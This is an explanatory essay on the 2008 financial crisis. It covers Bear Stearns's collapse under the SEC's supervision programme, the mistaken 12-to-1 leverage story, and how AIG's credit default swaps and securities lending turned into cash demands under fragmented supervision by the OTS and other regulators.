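Bear Stearns prepared for a funding crisis more realistically than the programme required. The SEC's liquidity test assumed that a firm might lose its unsecured loans for a year but could still borrow against good securities. Starting in November 2006, Bear Stearns shifted from unsecured borrowing towards secured loans and tried to get lenders to commit to them in advance. It also ran a 60-day test that did not assume secured funding would remain available. Its liquid assets grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, compared with the $5 billion the SEC required.

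In the week of March 10, 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Lenders refused to renew its repo loans, even when the collateral was securities from government-backed agencies and was worth more than the loans. Clients moved their cash elsewhere. On Friday, March 14, JPMorgan Chase relayed emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, from which Bear Stearns could not borrow directly. On Sunday, JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm with Federal Reserve support. By Bear Stearns's own figures, its capital ratio had stayed above 10 percent throughout.

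Cox described this as a run on a well-capitalized firm. The SEC Office of Inspector General thought it entirely possible that too little capital had made lenders unwilling to lend, though its audit did not set out to establish the cause. Investors had been demanding higher yields on the firm's debt. A ten-year bond that Bear Stearns had recently sold at a yield 3.62 percentage points above the Treasury rate was trading at 4.60 points above it by March. Kyle found no sign that the SEC's staff had pressed the firm to raise capital before then, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008.

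These explanations are compatible. A repo lender with good collateral has little reason to worry about the borrower's capital until the borrower seems likely to fail. The lender may then prefer to get its cash back rather than go to the trouble of seizing and selling the securities.

The division called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and relied on informal notes. The Inspector General answered that his auditors had talked with the division regularly for five months, and that the division had not answered two sets of their questions. The notes may well omit things the staff told Bear Stearns in conversation. But the division gave no example of getting the firm to cut its mortgage holdings or raise capital in time, and it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

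### Why the programme ended

By late September 2008 the programme had almost no firms left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox ended the programme on September 26. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme's mandate looked weak and its supervision suffered because firms could withdraw at will. He also blamed Congress for leaving this gap in the Act of 1999.

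Cox was right about the law, but this explains only part of the failure. Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity standards until the week it collapsed, so a compulsory supervisor with the same standards would have passed it too. Cox conceded as much when he told the Inspector General that the SEC had taken its measures from bank regulation "with unfortunate results". The division compared itself to a builder who raises a ten-foot levee where the international standard is eight feet, and then faces a fifteen-foot surge. That is a fair defence of its calculations, but it does not excuse the staff for doing so little about risks they had written down.

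### The mistaken story of the 12-to-1 limit

Many accounts wrongly blame the SEC for scrapping a rule in 2004 that had limited investment banks to $12 of debt for each dollar of capital. In these accounts, the firms then borrowed as much as $33. The economist Andrew Lo traces the error to Lee Pickard, a former SEC official who helped draft the original rule and criticized the 2004 change in August 2008. *The New York Times* reported that the change had loosened the capital rules and that leverage then rose sharply. Well-known economists, including Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder, repeated the error.

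The net capital rule applied to the broker-dealer and never to the parent company. Net capital is roughly a firm's liquid capital after deductions for the risk of the securities it holds. A broker-dealer could satisfy the rule in either of two ways:

| Test | What it required | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt test | Unsecured debt of no more than 15 times net capital, with an early warning at 12 times | Other broker-dealers |
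| Customer test | Net capital of at least 2 percent of what customers owed the firm, or $250,000 if that was more | The large investment banks' broker-dealers |

The 15-to-1 limit therefore existed, but it did not apply to these firms, and 12-to-1 was only a warning level within it. A large broker-dealer whose customers owed it $10 billion needed at least $200 million of net capital, regardless of its total debt. The rule still restrained borrowing indirectly, because a firm that borrowed to buy more securities had to make larger deductions when calculating its net capital.

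The 2004 change let firms in the programme calculate those deductions with their own models instead of the standard method. In an invented example, a broker-dealer with $100 million of spare capital could add $1 billion of bonds if it had to deduct 10 percent of their value, but $2.5 billion if its model put the deduction at 4 percent. James Kwak made this kind of argument against Lo in Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012). He agreed that the permitted ratio had not changed, but argued that the SEC's denial of having undone any leverage restrictions was true "only in a very narrow sense". A new warning level partly offset the change, since these broker-dealers had to notify the SEC if their capital before deductions for market and credit risk fell below $5 billion.

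Leverage had been very high long before 2004. Lo cites GAO figures for the parent companies of four of the five banks. At the end of 1998, three of them had assets of at least 28 times their equity, a higher ratio than at the end of 2006. Bear Stearns's ratio was also above 28 in 1998, and had reached about 33 shortly before the bank failed.

These figures disprove the claim that a 12-to-1 cap limited the firms' leverage until 2004, but they don't show how much the firms would have borrowed under the old deductions. The published ratios may also be too low, because SEC staff believed in early 2006 that Bear Stearns was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter to lower its reported leverage. The Inspector General made a milder version of the same mistake when he wrote that Bear Stearns was highly leveraged "as a result" of the programme's lack of a leverage limit, since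 the firm had already been highly leveraged six years before the programme existed.

A better criticism is that the SEC gained some authority over the parent companies in 2004 but set no leverage limit for them, although bank regulators had one. The division called such limits crude. Leverage limits treat a Treasury bond and an emerging-market share as equally risky, and they encourage firms to move assets off the balance sheet into structures such as structured investment vehicles (SIVs). Citigroup's history supports the second point. But Bear Stearns held large amounts of mortgage securities on its own balance sheet, where a leverage limit would have counted them.

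## How AIG's swaps and securities lending became demands for cash

A leverage limit would have caught less of the mortgage risk at AIG, because the debts that AIG insured through credit default swaps did not appear as assets on its balance sheet. AIG had more than $1 trillion of assets and 76 million customers. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold the swaps. AIG also lent out bonds that belonged to its life insurers and put much of the cash it received into mortgage securities. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) estimates that the two businesses had lost a combined $50 billion or so by September 16, 2008, the day the government rescued AIG. AIG ran out of cash before anyone could establish whether it was bankrupt, because both businesses gave the other side the right to demand money early.

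### The legal exemption

Credit default swaps work much like insurance policies, and Joseph Cassano (2010), who ran AIG Financial Products, described them in testimony as "insurance-like protection". But unlike a buyer of fire insurance, a buyer of a swap didn't have to own what it covered, so an investor could buy one as a bet that someone else's bond would default.

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked for public comment on whether swaps and other privately negotiated derivatives needed more federal rules, without proposing any yet. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt objected publicly the same day and later asked Congress to stop her. Their objection was partly legal. Federal law required most futures to trade on an exchange, so if the CFTC treated swaps as futures, a party losing money on an existing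 swap might ask a court to void it. That autumn Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

Congress made the exemption permanent in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The Act excluded most swaps between large firms from the CFTC's authority. It let the SEC act against fraud in swaps based on securities but did not let it require sellers to register them. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have voided the contracts. Congress declared existing swaps valid without letting an agency set rules on capital or collateral, though it could have done both. Sheila Bair (2010), who headed the FDIC, later described an "almost complete lack of regulation" of such derivatives.

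State insurance law was the other possible source of authority. In June 2000, the New York insurance department ruled that a credit default swap was not insurance if the seller had to pay even if the buyer had suffered no loss. The FCIC concluded that deregulation had barred state supervisors from regulating AIG's swaps, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011).

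"Barred" is probably too strong. Days after AIG's rescue, New York announced that it would regulate swaps as insurance when the buyer owned the underlying debt. It later shelved the plan, but the announcement suggests that the department thought it still had some power. The state may therefore have had some authority that it did not use. But AIG Financial Products was not a licensed insurer and worked mainly from Connecticut and London, so a different ruling in New York might not have applied to it.

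### What an insurer would have had to set aside

The FCIC named three things that would have changed if AIG's swaps had counted as insurance:

| | Seller under insurance rules | AIG Financial Products |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside | Adequate capital reserves | No capital charge when it booked the swaps |
| Promises to post collateral | Forbidden | Common |
| Buyers who did not own the debt | Forbidden | Allowed |

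The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) argues that the missing capital charge led AIG to underprice the swaps and sell too many of them.

The bank capital rules of the time give a rough idea of how much "adequate" reserves would have been. At the end of 2007, AIG was insuring $78 billion of the CDOs that caused most of its losses. A bank that owned the same amount of top-rated securities needed capital of 1.6 percent, or about $1.25 billion. At the full 8 percent rate for business loans, it would have needed $6.2 billion. AIG lost more than $30 billion on these swaps. Reserves on either scale would have made the business less profitable, and so perhaps smaller, but they would not have covered the losses.

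The ban on promising collateral would probably have mattered more. An insurer pays when the debt it has insured defaults. AIG had no loss from an actual default on these swaps until the last quarter of 2008, when it lost $15 million. By then it had handed over tens of billions of dollars in collateral because the market value of the CDOs had fallen.

### How a bank could cut its capital charge from 8 percent to 1.6 percent

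European banks bought most of AIG's swaps to reduce their regulatory capital under Basel I, the international capital rules of 1988, and fear of default had little to do with it. Elias Habayeb explained in *Memorandum from E Habayeb Re Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an AIG document, that these rules made a bank hold capital against a whole portfolio of loans, even if the risk on the safest part was remote. A bank could lower the requirement by buying protection from a regulated institution such as Banque AIG, a French bank that belonged to AIG Financial Products.

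The Congressional Oversight Panel gives the example of a bank that needs $80 million of capital for $1 billion of loans. The bank divides the loans into a junior layer, which takes the first $80 million of losses, and a second layer of $920 million, which Banque AIG insures.

Without the swap, the bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of the $920 million senior layer, or $73.6 million. With the swap, the bank can treat the layer as a claim on another bank, which counted at a fifth of its value under Basel I. The capital charge falls to 1.6 percent, or $14.7 million. This frees about $59 million, enough to support more than $700 million of new business loans. The total saving also depended on what the bank did with the junior layer and how its regulator treated it. Home mortgages already counted at half their value, so their charge fell from 4 percent instead of 8.

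Banque AIG passed the risk to AIG Financial Products through matching contracts, and no regulator required AIG Financial Products to hold capital against them. The rule rewarded banks for buying protection from a regulated bank, although the risk ended up with a firm that was not one. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called the deals a "balance sheet rental".

The price suited both the banks and AIG. According to the *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which gives the side of AIG's former chief executive, AIG took on about 90 percent of the credit risk in banks' unused credit lines for less than the capital charge would have cost the banks. AIG thought losses on that layer were extremely unlikely, and on these swaps it was largely right.

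### Why $78 billion of swaps did the damage

AIG Financial Products sold its first credit default swap in 1998, to JP Morgan. At the end of 2007 it had swaps outstanding on $527 billion of debt:

| What AIG insured | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans, mainly for European banks | $230 billion | Very small losses; less than $500 million of collateral by the rescue, including the mortgage swaps in the next row |
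| Prime home mortgages, mainly for European banks | $149 billion | As above |
| Corporate debt and pools of company loans | $70 billion | $2.3 billion of collateral by the end of 2008 |
| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | Over 90 percent of the swap losses in 2007 and 2008 |

The losses came from only 125 of AIG Financial Products' roughly 44,000 contracts. In 2007 alone, the unit lost $11.5 billion on swaps, twice its total net income from 1994 to 2006.

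The first "multi-sector" CDOs pooled debts as different as aircraft leases, mobile home loans and mutual fund fees. According to the FCIC, after several of these did badly, many bankers and managers blamed the variety and turned to subprime and other nonprime mortgages, which they believed they understood. At the end of September 2008, AIG was still insuring $72 billion of multi-sector CDOs, of which $55 billion had some subprime exposure.

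AIG insured only the super-senior tranche, so it would pay for defaults only after all the layers below, including one rated AAA, had lost money. It relied on a model of defaults. In an earlier version of their study, McDonald and Paulson (2014) report that AIG set the terms so that the model showed no losses, with 99.85 percent confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. The model did not cover a fall in the market price of a CDO that was still paying, or the collateral AIG would then owe.

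In December 2005, AIG Financial Products decided to stop insuring subprime CDOs because, according to AIG's lawyers, lending standards were getting worse. But it kept the swaps it had already sold and hedged them only slightly. The Congressional Oversight Panel stresses that managers of some CDOs could replace old loans with newer, weaker ones after AIG had agreed to insure them. This was a flaw in the contracts, but by the Panel's count such replacements made up less than a tenth of the portfolio, so most of the trouble came from what AIG had knowingly agreed to insure.

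Selling a swap has the same economic effect as borrowing money to buy the debt. McDonald and Paulson imagine an investor who borrows $50 at 5 percent and buys bonds that pay 15 percent. If the bonds pay in full, the investor earns $5. If they lose $20 of their value, the investor has $30 and owes $52.50, a loss of $22.50. A swap seller who charged $5 to insure the same bonds would gain or lose the same amounts. Counting AIG's swaps as debt bought with borrowed money raises its assets at the end of 2007 from about 11 times its equity to nearly 17 times. The adjustment is crude, because it treats a swap on safe corporate loans like one on a subprime CDO, but it shows how much borrowing the published balance sheet left out.

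### The collateral terms

A collateral call is a demand for cash or securities to cover a contract's fall in market value. If the price recovers, the seller gets the collateral back. But the seller has to find that collateral in the meantime, even if it feels sure that the price will recover.

AIG's contracts differed from buyer to buyer. Many had a threshold, a fall in value that AIG did not have to cover as long as its credit rating stayed high. Goldman Sachs had 44 contracts covering $17.09 billion, with a 4 percent threshold as long as AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA range. The French bank Société Générale had 38 contracts covering $18.64 billion, with an 8 percent threshold that shrank if AIG's rating or the CDO's rating fell. The Royal Bank of Scotland had $1.35 billion of coverage with no threshold.

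Suppose the CDOs behind Goldman's contracts lose 10 percent of their value, and treat the 44 contracts as one. The fall is worth $1.709 billion. The threshold is 4 percent of $17.09 billion, or $684 million. On the usual reading of such a clause, AIG owes only the excess, which is $1.025 billion. Now suppose, as an assumption, that a downgrade of AIG removes the threshold altogether:

| Fall in the CDOs' value | Size of the fall | AIG owes with the threshold | AIG owes without it |
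|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $513 million | Nothing | $513 million |
| 10% | $1,709 million | $1,025 million | $1,709 million |
| 30% | $5,127 million | $4,443 million | $5,127 million |

In the 10 percent case, the downgrade requires AIG to post another $684 million in collateral, even though the CDOs have not lost any more value that day. The threshold had acted like a loan from Goldman to AIG, and the downgrade makes that loan due just when AIG will find it hardest to borrow.

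Buyers began to call for collateral in the summer of 2007. The CDOs hardly traded, so AIG could argue that low prices were a temporary distortion, and for a time it usually negotiated an amount. This became harder once the rating agencies downgraded many of the CDOs and other large holders reported losses on theirs.

*Pretrade and risk-based clearing* (Balson and Rausser, 2016) tests whether stricter collateral rules would have helped. It models a clearing house between AIG and the buyers of its swaps, which would have collected money when each contract started, to cover possible future losses, and more as prices fell. Using an index of subprime mortgage securities, the paper estimates that these demands on AIG would have come earlier than the real ones and been larger at first, but would have reached a similar total by August 2008.

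Balson and Rausser, who had themselves proposed this kind of clearing, infer that it would probably have led AIG to hedge or sell much of its position in time. That inference goes beyond their calculation, but it is plausible because a seller that must put up cash on the first day can hardly treat the swap as risk-free.

### The calls of September 2008

AIG had lost its AAA rating in 2005, and the three main rating agencies lowered its rating again in the spring of 2008. On Monday, September 15, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three downgraded it once more, to the A range. The calls on the multi-sector swaps rose by $8.6 billion:

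| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

Société Générale accounted for about $5.6 billion of the jump and Goldman for $1.1 billion. Neither increase fits the example above. An 8 percent threshold on Société Générale's contracts was worth only about $1.5 billion, so other terms or lower valuations must explain most of its increase. Goldman's call on September 12 was already more than half of the $17.09 billion its contracts had covered the previous December.

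AIG had $1 trillion of assets but could not easily raise $12 billion, because its insurers held most of its cash and easily sold assets. The FCIC explains in its chapter *September 2008* that the insurers' regulators did not let cash move freely to the parent company, let alone on to AIG Financial Products. Those restrictions protected policyholders, but the parent had guaranteed AIG Financial Products' debts on the strength of a credit rating that depended mainly on the insurers. Swap buyers had relied on the wealth of the whole group, but AIG could use only part of it to pay them.

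### How securities lending turned insurers' bonds into mortgage bets

Securities lending is normally routine. A life insurer owns a corporate bond that it plans to hold for years. A broker borrows the bond, perhaps to deliver it to a customer, and gives the insurer cash as collateral. The insurer invests the cash safely, pays the broker part of the interest and keeps the rest. When the broker returns the bond, the insurer returns the cash.

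A central unit at AIG ran the securities lending for the life insurers and split the profit equally with them. Nearly all the loans lasted a month. The programme grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to a peak of $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. That year AIG's American life insurers had 19 percent of their assets on loan, while MetLife, another active lender, never went above 10 percent.

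AIG began to put much of the cash into mortgage securities in late 2005, around the time AIG Financial Products decided that subprime CDOs had become too risky to insure. By the end of 2007, 65 percent of the cash was in securities that depended directly or indirectly on house prices and mortgage defaults. Another 19 percent was in corporate bonds, and the remaining 16 percent was held as cash or in short-term investments. Securities lenders in an industry survey had an average of 33 percent in mortgage and other asset-backed securities. Long-term investments were therefore fairly common in this business, but AIG had about twice the usual share in the mortgage-related securities that failed.

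Suppose an insurer lends a bond worth $100, receives $102 and invests it in AIG's proportions. About $66 goes into mortgage-related securities, $19 into corporate bonds and $16 into cash. The mortgage-related securities then lose half their value, and the broker returns the bond. The insurer owes $102 but can raise only about $69 from its investments. It can sell the returned bond to pay the broker, but it has still lost $33 that backed its policies. A fall of one-half is plausible, since the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later paid about 52 percent of face value for the mortgage securities left in the programme.

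As long as new borrowers replaced those who left, AIG did not have to sell anything. During 2008 borrowers shortened their loans and then began to end them. To keep borrowers, AIG accepted less cash than the bonds were worth, sometimes as little as 90 percent of their value, and the parent company made up the difference. The programme had become a way to raise cash, and it was running at a loss. On September 15, the day of the downgrade, AIG had to pay $5.2 billion to borrowers who returned bonds. Between September 12 and the end of the month, borrowers demanded $24 billion.

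The life insurers lost about $21 billion on the programme in 2008. They looked well capitalized at the end of that year only because AIG had put $19 billion of rescue money into them. When McDonald and Paulson subtracted that money from the capital of the 11 largest, eight had negative capital. The worst case was AIG Annuity, a Texas insurer with nearly 40 percent of its assets on loan. It ended the year with $3.2 billion of capital, but without the rescue money its capital would have been negative $2.8 billion.

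State insurance regulators disagreed that the securities lending programme was so dangerous. Michael Moriarty of New York's insurance department said that without the trouble at AIG Financial Products, the insurers and their parent company would together have had enough assets to keep every insurer solvent. The Congressional Oversight Panel replied that this assumed the parent's money was not needed for the swaps, which it called "a big assumption". The department later said that the insurers had enough assets even without the parent's help.

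McDonald and Paulson's figures give the regulators some support, because AIG's life insurers together would still have had about $3.4 billion of capital without the rescue. But the surplus was concentrated in a few companies. One insurer's surplus does not automatically protect another's policyholders, and regulators would have had to approve any transfer. The regulators are probably right that fear about the swaps sped up the run on the lending programme, but the mortgage losses came from the programme's own investments.

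### The rescue

After Lehman's bankruptcy, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs tried and failed to assemble a group of banks to lend to AIG. On September 16 the Federal Reserve offered a loan of up to $85 billion, secured by most of AIG's assets. The government later added loans and share purchases, bringing the help available to AIG to $182.3 billion. At least $58 billion of that help went to problems caused by securities lending, including the $19 billion for the life insurers.

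To end the swaps, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up a company called Maiden Lane III and lent it most of the money to buy CDOs from the banks that had insured them with AIG. GAO explains that the banks agreed in return to cancel their swaps. A second company, Maiden Lane II, bought the mortgage securities from the lending programme. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion on AIG. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012 and reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion for the government.

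### Whether AIG's assets were "money good"

AIG's managers maintained that its mortgage investments were "money good", meaning that they would pay in full if AIG could hold on to them. In August 2007 Cassano told investors he could not see a reasonable scenario of AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions". If that was true, AIG was a sound firm that was only short of cash. The government's eventual profit does not show that the securities paid in full, because that profit depended on the low prices the Maiden Lane companies paid and on the terms of the government's loans and shares.

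McDonald and Paulson tested the claim directly by following the securities until October 2014:

| | Mortgage securities from the lending programme | CDOs that AIG had insured |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid in late 2008, as a share of face value | About 52% | 47% |
| Return while the Maiden Lane companies held them | 17% | 35% |
| Securities with write-downs by October 2014 | 36% | 59% |
| Write-downs as a share of original face value | 5% | 12% |

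A write-down is a permanent loss of some principal. More than half of the CDO tranches had taken one, so the claim in its strict form was false. The figures are likely to rise, because senior tranches take losses last and about a third of the principal was still outstanding.

A weaker version of the claim is better supported. Market prices for the CDOs in 2008 were less than half their face value, while write-downs six years later came to 12 percent. Part of that discount was fair compensation for risk and delay, but part probably reflected a shortage of buyers. McDonald and Paulson decline to say whether the 2008 prices were correct, because government help for the economy affected what happened afterwards.

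AIG as a whole lost $99 billion in 2008, having begun the year with $96 billion of equity. The loss makes it very hard to believe that AIG was only short of cash. It does not prove that AIG was beyond saving in September, because part of it came from steep falls in market prices, some of which later reversed. But even if every CDO had eventually paid in full, AIG had signed contracts that made the CDOs' market prices matter in the meantime.

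### What the swap buyers stood to lose

If AIG had gone bankrupt on September 16, its swap buyers could have kept the $22.4 billion of collateral they already held, because bankruptcy law lets holders of derivatives keep collateral that other creditors would have to wait for. They would have had to queue with other creditors for the missing $11.4 billion. Six banks were owed about $10 billion of it:

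| Bank | Missing collateral | Share of the bank's equity | Assets it would have to sell to restore its leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $4.2 billion | 7.6% | $128 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $2.5 billion | 5.4% | $59 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $1.0 billion | 2.7% | $24 billion |
| UBS | $1.0 billion | 2.4% | $43 billion |
| DZ Bank | $0.7 billion | 7.0% | $47 billion |
| Rabobank | $0.6 billion | 1.3% | $12 billion |

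On these figures, none of the six banks would have failed from the direct loss alone. But the estimate covers only the day of the rescue, and it probably understates what a bankruptcy would have cost them, because the CDOs kept losing value and the banks would no longer have had insurance on them. AIG paid another $17.7 billion in swap collateral between the rescue and the end of the year, well above the $11.4 billion shortfall on the day of the rescue.

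That $17.7 billion is also McDonald and Paulson's minimum estimate of what the swap buyers gained from the rescue. Press reports put the gain at $62 billion, but that figure included collateral the banks would have kept in a bankruptcy and nearly $27 billion that Maiden Lane III paid for the CDOs at their estimated market value. The Congressional Oversight Panel objected that the government had paid every buyer in full without asking any of them to accept a loss, and that objection does not depend on the larger figure.

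The right-hand column of the table totals $312 billion. This figure assumes that each bank would have sold assets rather than raise new capital, so it is a rough measure of the pressure on prices, not a forecast. Selling even part of that amount could have spread losses to firms that had never dealt with AIG. Other firms also could not have looked up the six banks and their exposures that week, and a lender that did not know which banks AIG owed had reason to avoid any bank that might be among them.

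## What AIG's supervisors saw and could do

AIG's supervisors were better placed than those lenders because between them they could examine almost every part of the group. Only the OTS, an agency for savings institutions, had a claim to see all of it, and only because AIG owned one small bank. The OTS chartered AIG Federal Savings Bank in 1999, and the bank opened in May 2000. Under the Home Owners' Loan Act, the OTS supervised any company that owned a federal savings bank, however large its other businesses. At the end of 2008, AIG's bank had $1.27 billion of assets, which the Congressional Oversight Panel puts at 0.14 percent of the group's total.

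### Whether AIG chose the OTS

Some commentators have speculated that AIG opened the thrift mainly to get a lax supervisor. Eric Dinallo, a former head of New York's insurance department, said in a 2010 statement to the FCIC that AIG "was able to select" the OTS by buying a small savings institution. AIG opened a new thrift rather than buying one, but either step would have put it under OTS supervision.

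The dates don't fit the theory well, because AIG Financial Products began in 1987 and sold its first credit default swap in 1998, before AIG had the thrift. Without the thrift, AIG would have had no compulsory group supervisor, so owning the thrift probably brought it more federal scrutiny. The thrift also did real business. It made enough home loans, and made them badly enough, that in June 2007 the OTS had AIG set aside $128 million to offer borrowers affordable loans and refund excessive fees.

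The evidence that AIG chose its supervisor is stronger from 2005, when the European rule on group supervision took effect. AIG could then satisfy European regulators by keeping its thrift, and with it the OTS as its supervisor, which gave it a non-banking reason to own a thrift. The OTS had a financial reason to help, because its funding came largely from fees paid by the firms it supervised. Still, AIG was keeping a supervisor it already had, which is weaker evidence of regulator shopping than switching to a new one would be.

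### Who answered for each part

Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, counts more than 400 regulators with some responsibility for the group. In 2008 the main ones were these:

| Part of AIG | Supervisor | Limit on what it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company and savings bank | OTS | Relied on other regulators for the insurers |
| 71 American insurers | Insurance department of each insurer's home state | Examined the parent only as far as it affected the insurers |
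| Foreign insurers | More than 100 foreign authorities | Companies in their own countries |
| Agent that ran the American securities lending | SEC and the brokers' industry regulator, from 2006 | State departments, not these bodies, answered for the insurers' investments |
| AIG Financial Products, in Connecticut and London | OTS, as part of the group | The unit had no regulator of its own |
| Banque AIG, in Paris | Commission Bancaire, the French bank regulator | Saw the swaps unit's business only where it involved the bank |

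The state departments named a lead regulator for each type of insurance: Texas for life, Pennsylvania for property and casualty, New York for personal lines and Delaware for specialized cover. A lead state coordinated examinations but had no power over the other states. No state regulated AIG Financial Products, a point Dinallo stressed in testimony printed in Insurance Journal (2009).

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) did not regulate the London office either, according to The Independent's *AIG London unit not regulated by FSA*. But Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, testified in March 2009 that the OTS had sent examiners to London and had regular contact with the FSA, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-69*. He was rejecting a belief, which arose from the lack of FSA regulation, that the office was a rogue operation beyond anyone's reach.

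European supervisors had agreed to rely on the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to supervise AIG. French regulators made the decision on January 17, 2007, after consulting the British, according to the OTS press release *OTS Receives EU Equivalency Designation for Supervision of AIG* (2007). The Congressional Oversight Panel says this exempted the London office from European oversight, except for business that affected Banque AIG. The decision gave the OTS no new powers.

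The exemption came more than a year after the unit had decided to stop insuring subprime CDOs, so it cannot explain why AIG sold the swaps. It may, however, have prevented a second examination of the swaps in 2007. By August 2008 the OTS thought the French regulator might be pressing Banque AIG to reduce its dealings with AIG Financial Products because those dealings had grown so large. Authority was divided, so the French regulator could protect the bank in Paris but could not make AIG Financial Products safer.

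### What the OTS found, and when

For its first few years as AIG's supervisor, the OTS mainly examined how the group might affect the thrift. In late 2003 it began to examine large groups as a whole, and from 2004 it reviewed individual AIG businesses, including AIG Financial Products. It sent the findings of its 2005 examination to AIG's board in March 2006. According to Finn, the OTS criticized the swaps unit for poor documentation of complex transactions and for weaknesses in accounting policies, stress tests, credit risk measurement, lines of authority and how managers communicated the amount of risk they would accept. These were sensible complaints about procedure, but Finn's list does not include the size of the swap portfolio or the cash it might require.

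They also came three months after the unit had decided to stop selling subprime swaps, too late to affect those sales. That same month, six years after the OTS became group supervisor, its examiners returned to learn more about what the unit, AIG's most dangerous business, was selling. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *AIG Financial Products, Inc* (2006) describes a limited examination meant mainly to gather information for later ones. The examiners did not make a final assessment of the unit or decide whether it had fixed the problems found in 2005. They did notice that its first-quarter credit revenue had risen about fivefold in a year, to $129 million, mainly because it had more super-senior swaps outstanding.

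The OTS also held annual meetings, called supervisory colleges, with AIG's other main regulators. Finn dates the first to 2006 and Polakoff to 2005. AIG's managers attended part of each meeting, and the regulators then talked among themselves.

The next review of the swaps unit ran from April 23 to July 13, 2007, as the subprime market collapsed. According to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Targeted Review* (2007), the super-senior swaps had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in a year. The unit's risk systems calculated a risk of zero, because its models made a loss look almost impossible. The examiners recognized that the main system missed "potentially significant risks", but they accepted the unit's additional modelling and rated the swaps' risk as low.

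AIG told the examiners that $25.2 billion of the swaps had subprime exposure, about half the figure Polakoff later gave, although the two figures may be defined differently. The examiners postponed a detailed look at this exposure until 2008. Their review also left out the unit's treasury operations and capital, where they would most naturally have asked how the unit could pay a large collateral call. Two weeks after the review ended, Goldman Sachs made its first collateral call, for $1.8 billion.

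Finn testified that the OTS also recommended that the unit reconsider its modelling assumptions in light of the subprime market. In the review's summary, however, the OTS recommended only better measurement of possible future exposures and better reporting of credit limit breaches. The OTS may have given the advice about modelling elsewhere, but evidently did not treat it as a main finding.

The OTS became much more critical after AIG disclosed in February 2008 that it had problems valuing its swaps. In early March, Lee, who ran the OTS office for complex groups, wrote to AIG that the swaps unit had been able to limit access by the group's risk managers and accountants while doubts about its valuations grew (Lee, 2008). He also pointed out that two AIG businesses had limited their subprime exposure while two others had increased theirs. AIG's auditor had raised the same contradiction with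 AIG's managers in November 2007.

Lee lowered AIG's overall rating from 2 to 3, a grade for groups with moderate to severe weaknesses. He gave AIG 30 days to produce a plan for better valuations and oversight, with monthly reports and ways to measure progress. He did not ask it to reduce its exposure or hold more cash.

On August 11, 2008, five weeks before the rescue, OTS staff met officials of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who had long wanted such a meeting. One of those officials recorded in *AIG* (Coffey, 2008) that the OTS staff seemed "generally comfortable" with AIG's cash position. AIG had raised $20 billion in May and had $12 billion to $13 billion of it left. The OTS staff were confident AIG could raise more if it had to, though they had not yet read two rating agencies' latest statements on it.

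They also thought brokers borrowed AIG's bonds because the bonds were scarce, which would make the brokers less likely to pull out suddenly. Within days, Federal Reserve staff who supervised one of the borrowers reported that the borrower did not need the bonds and that AIG was lending them to raise cash. This information might have changed the OTS's view, and it came out only because the two agencies had finally begun to talk.

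### Whether the law tied the agency's hands

Finn defends the OTS by arguing that the law directed it to protect the thrift and never gave it authority over systemic risk. Congress first legislated on the owners of thrifts in 1959, and he argues that every later revision kept the same purpose. He adds that the swaps unit never did business with AIG's thrift, and that other supervisors were responsible for about 85 percent of the group, measured by capital.

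Judged by that purpose, the OTS did its job. It took formal action over the thrift's mortgage lending in June 2007, while its examiners were finding little wrong with the swaps. On September 16, 2008, it restricted the thrift's dealings with the rest of AIG, which the Congressional Oversight Panel calls the agency's most forceful protective step, and the thrift survived.

But the OTS had much wider power to examine AIG than to give it orders. It could examine the parent and its subsidiaries, and the 1999 Act's restrictions on examining insurers did not apply to the swaps unit. To restrict an activity, however, it needed reasonable cause to believe that the activity seriously endangered the thrift. In 2004 or 2005, AIG's lawyers could have argued that swaps sold from London and Connecticut posed no such danger to a small savings bank. Finn also asked Congress to let a future group supervisor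 set capital requirements for units with no regulator of their own, which suggests that the OTS doubted it already had that power.

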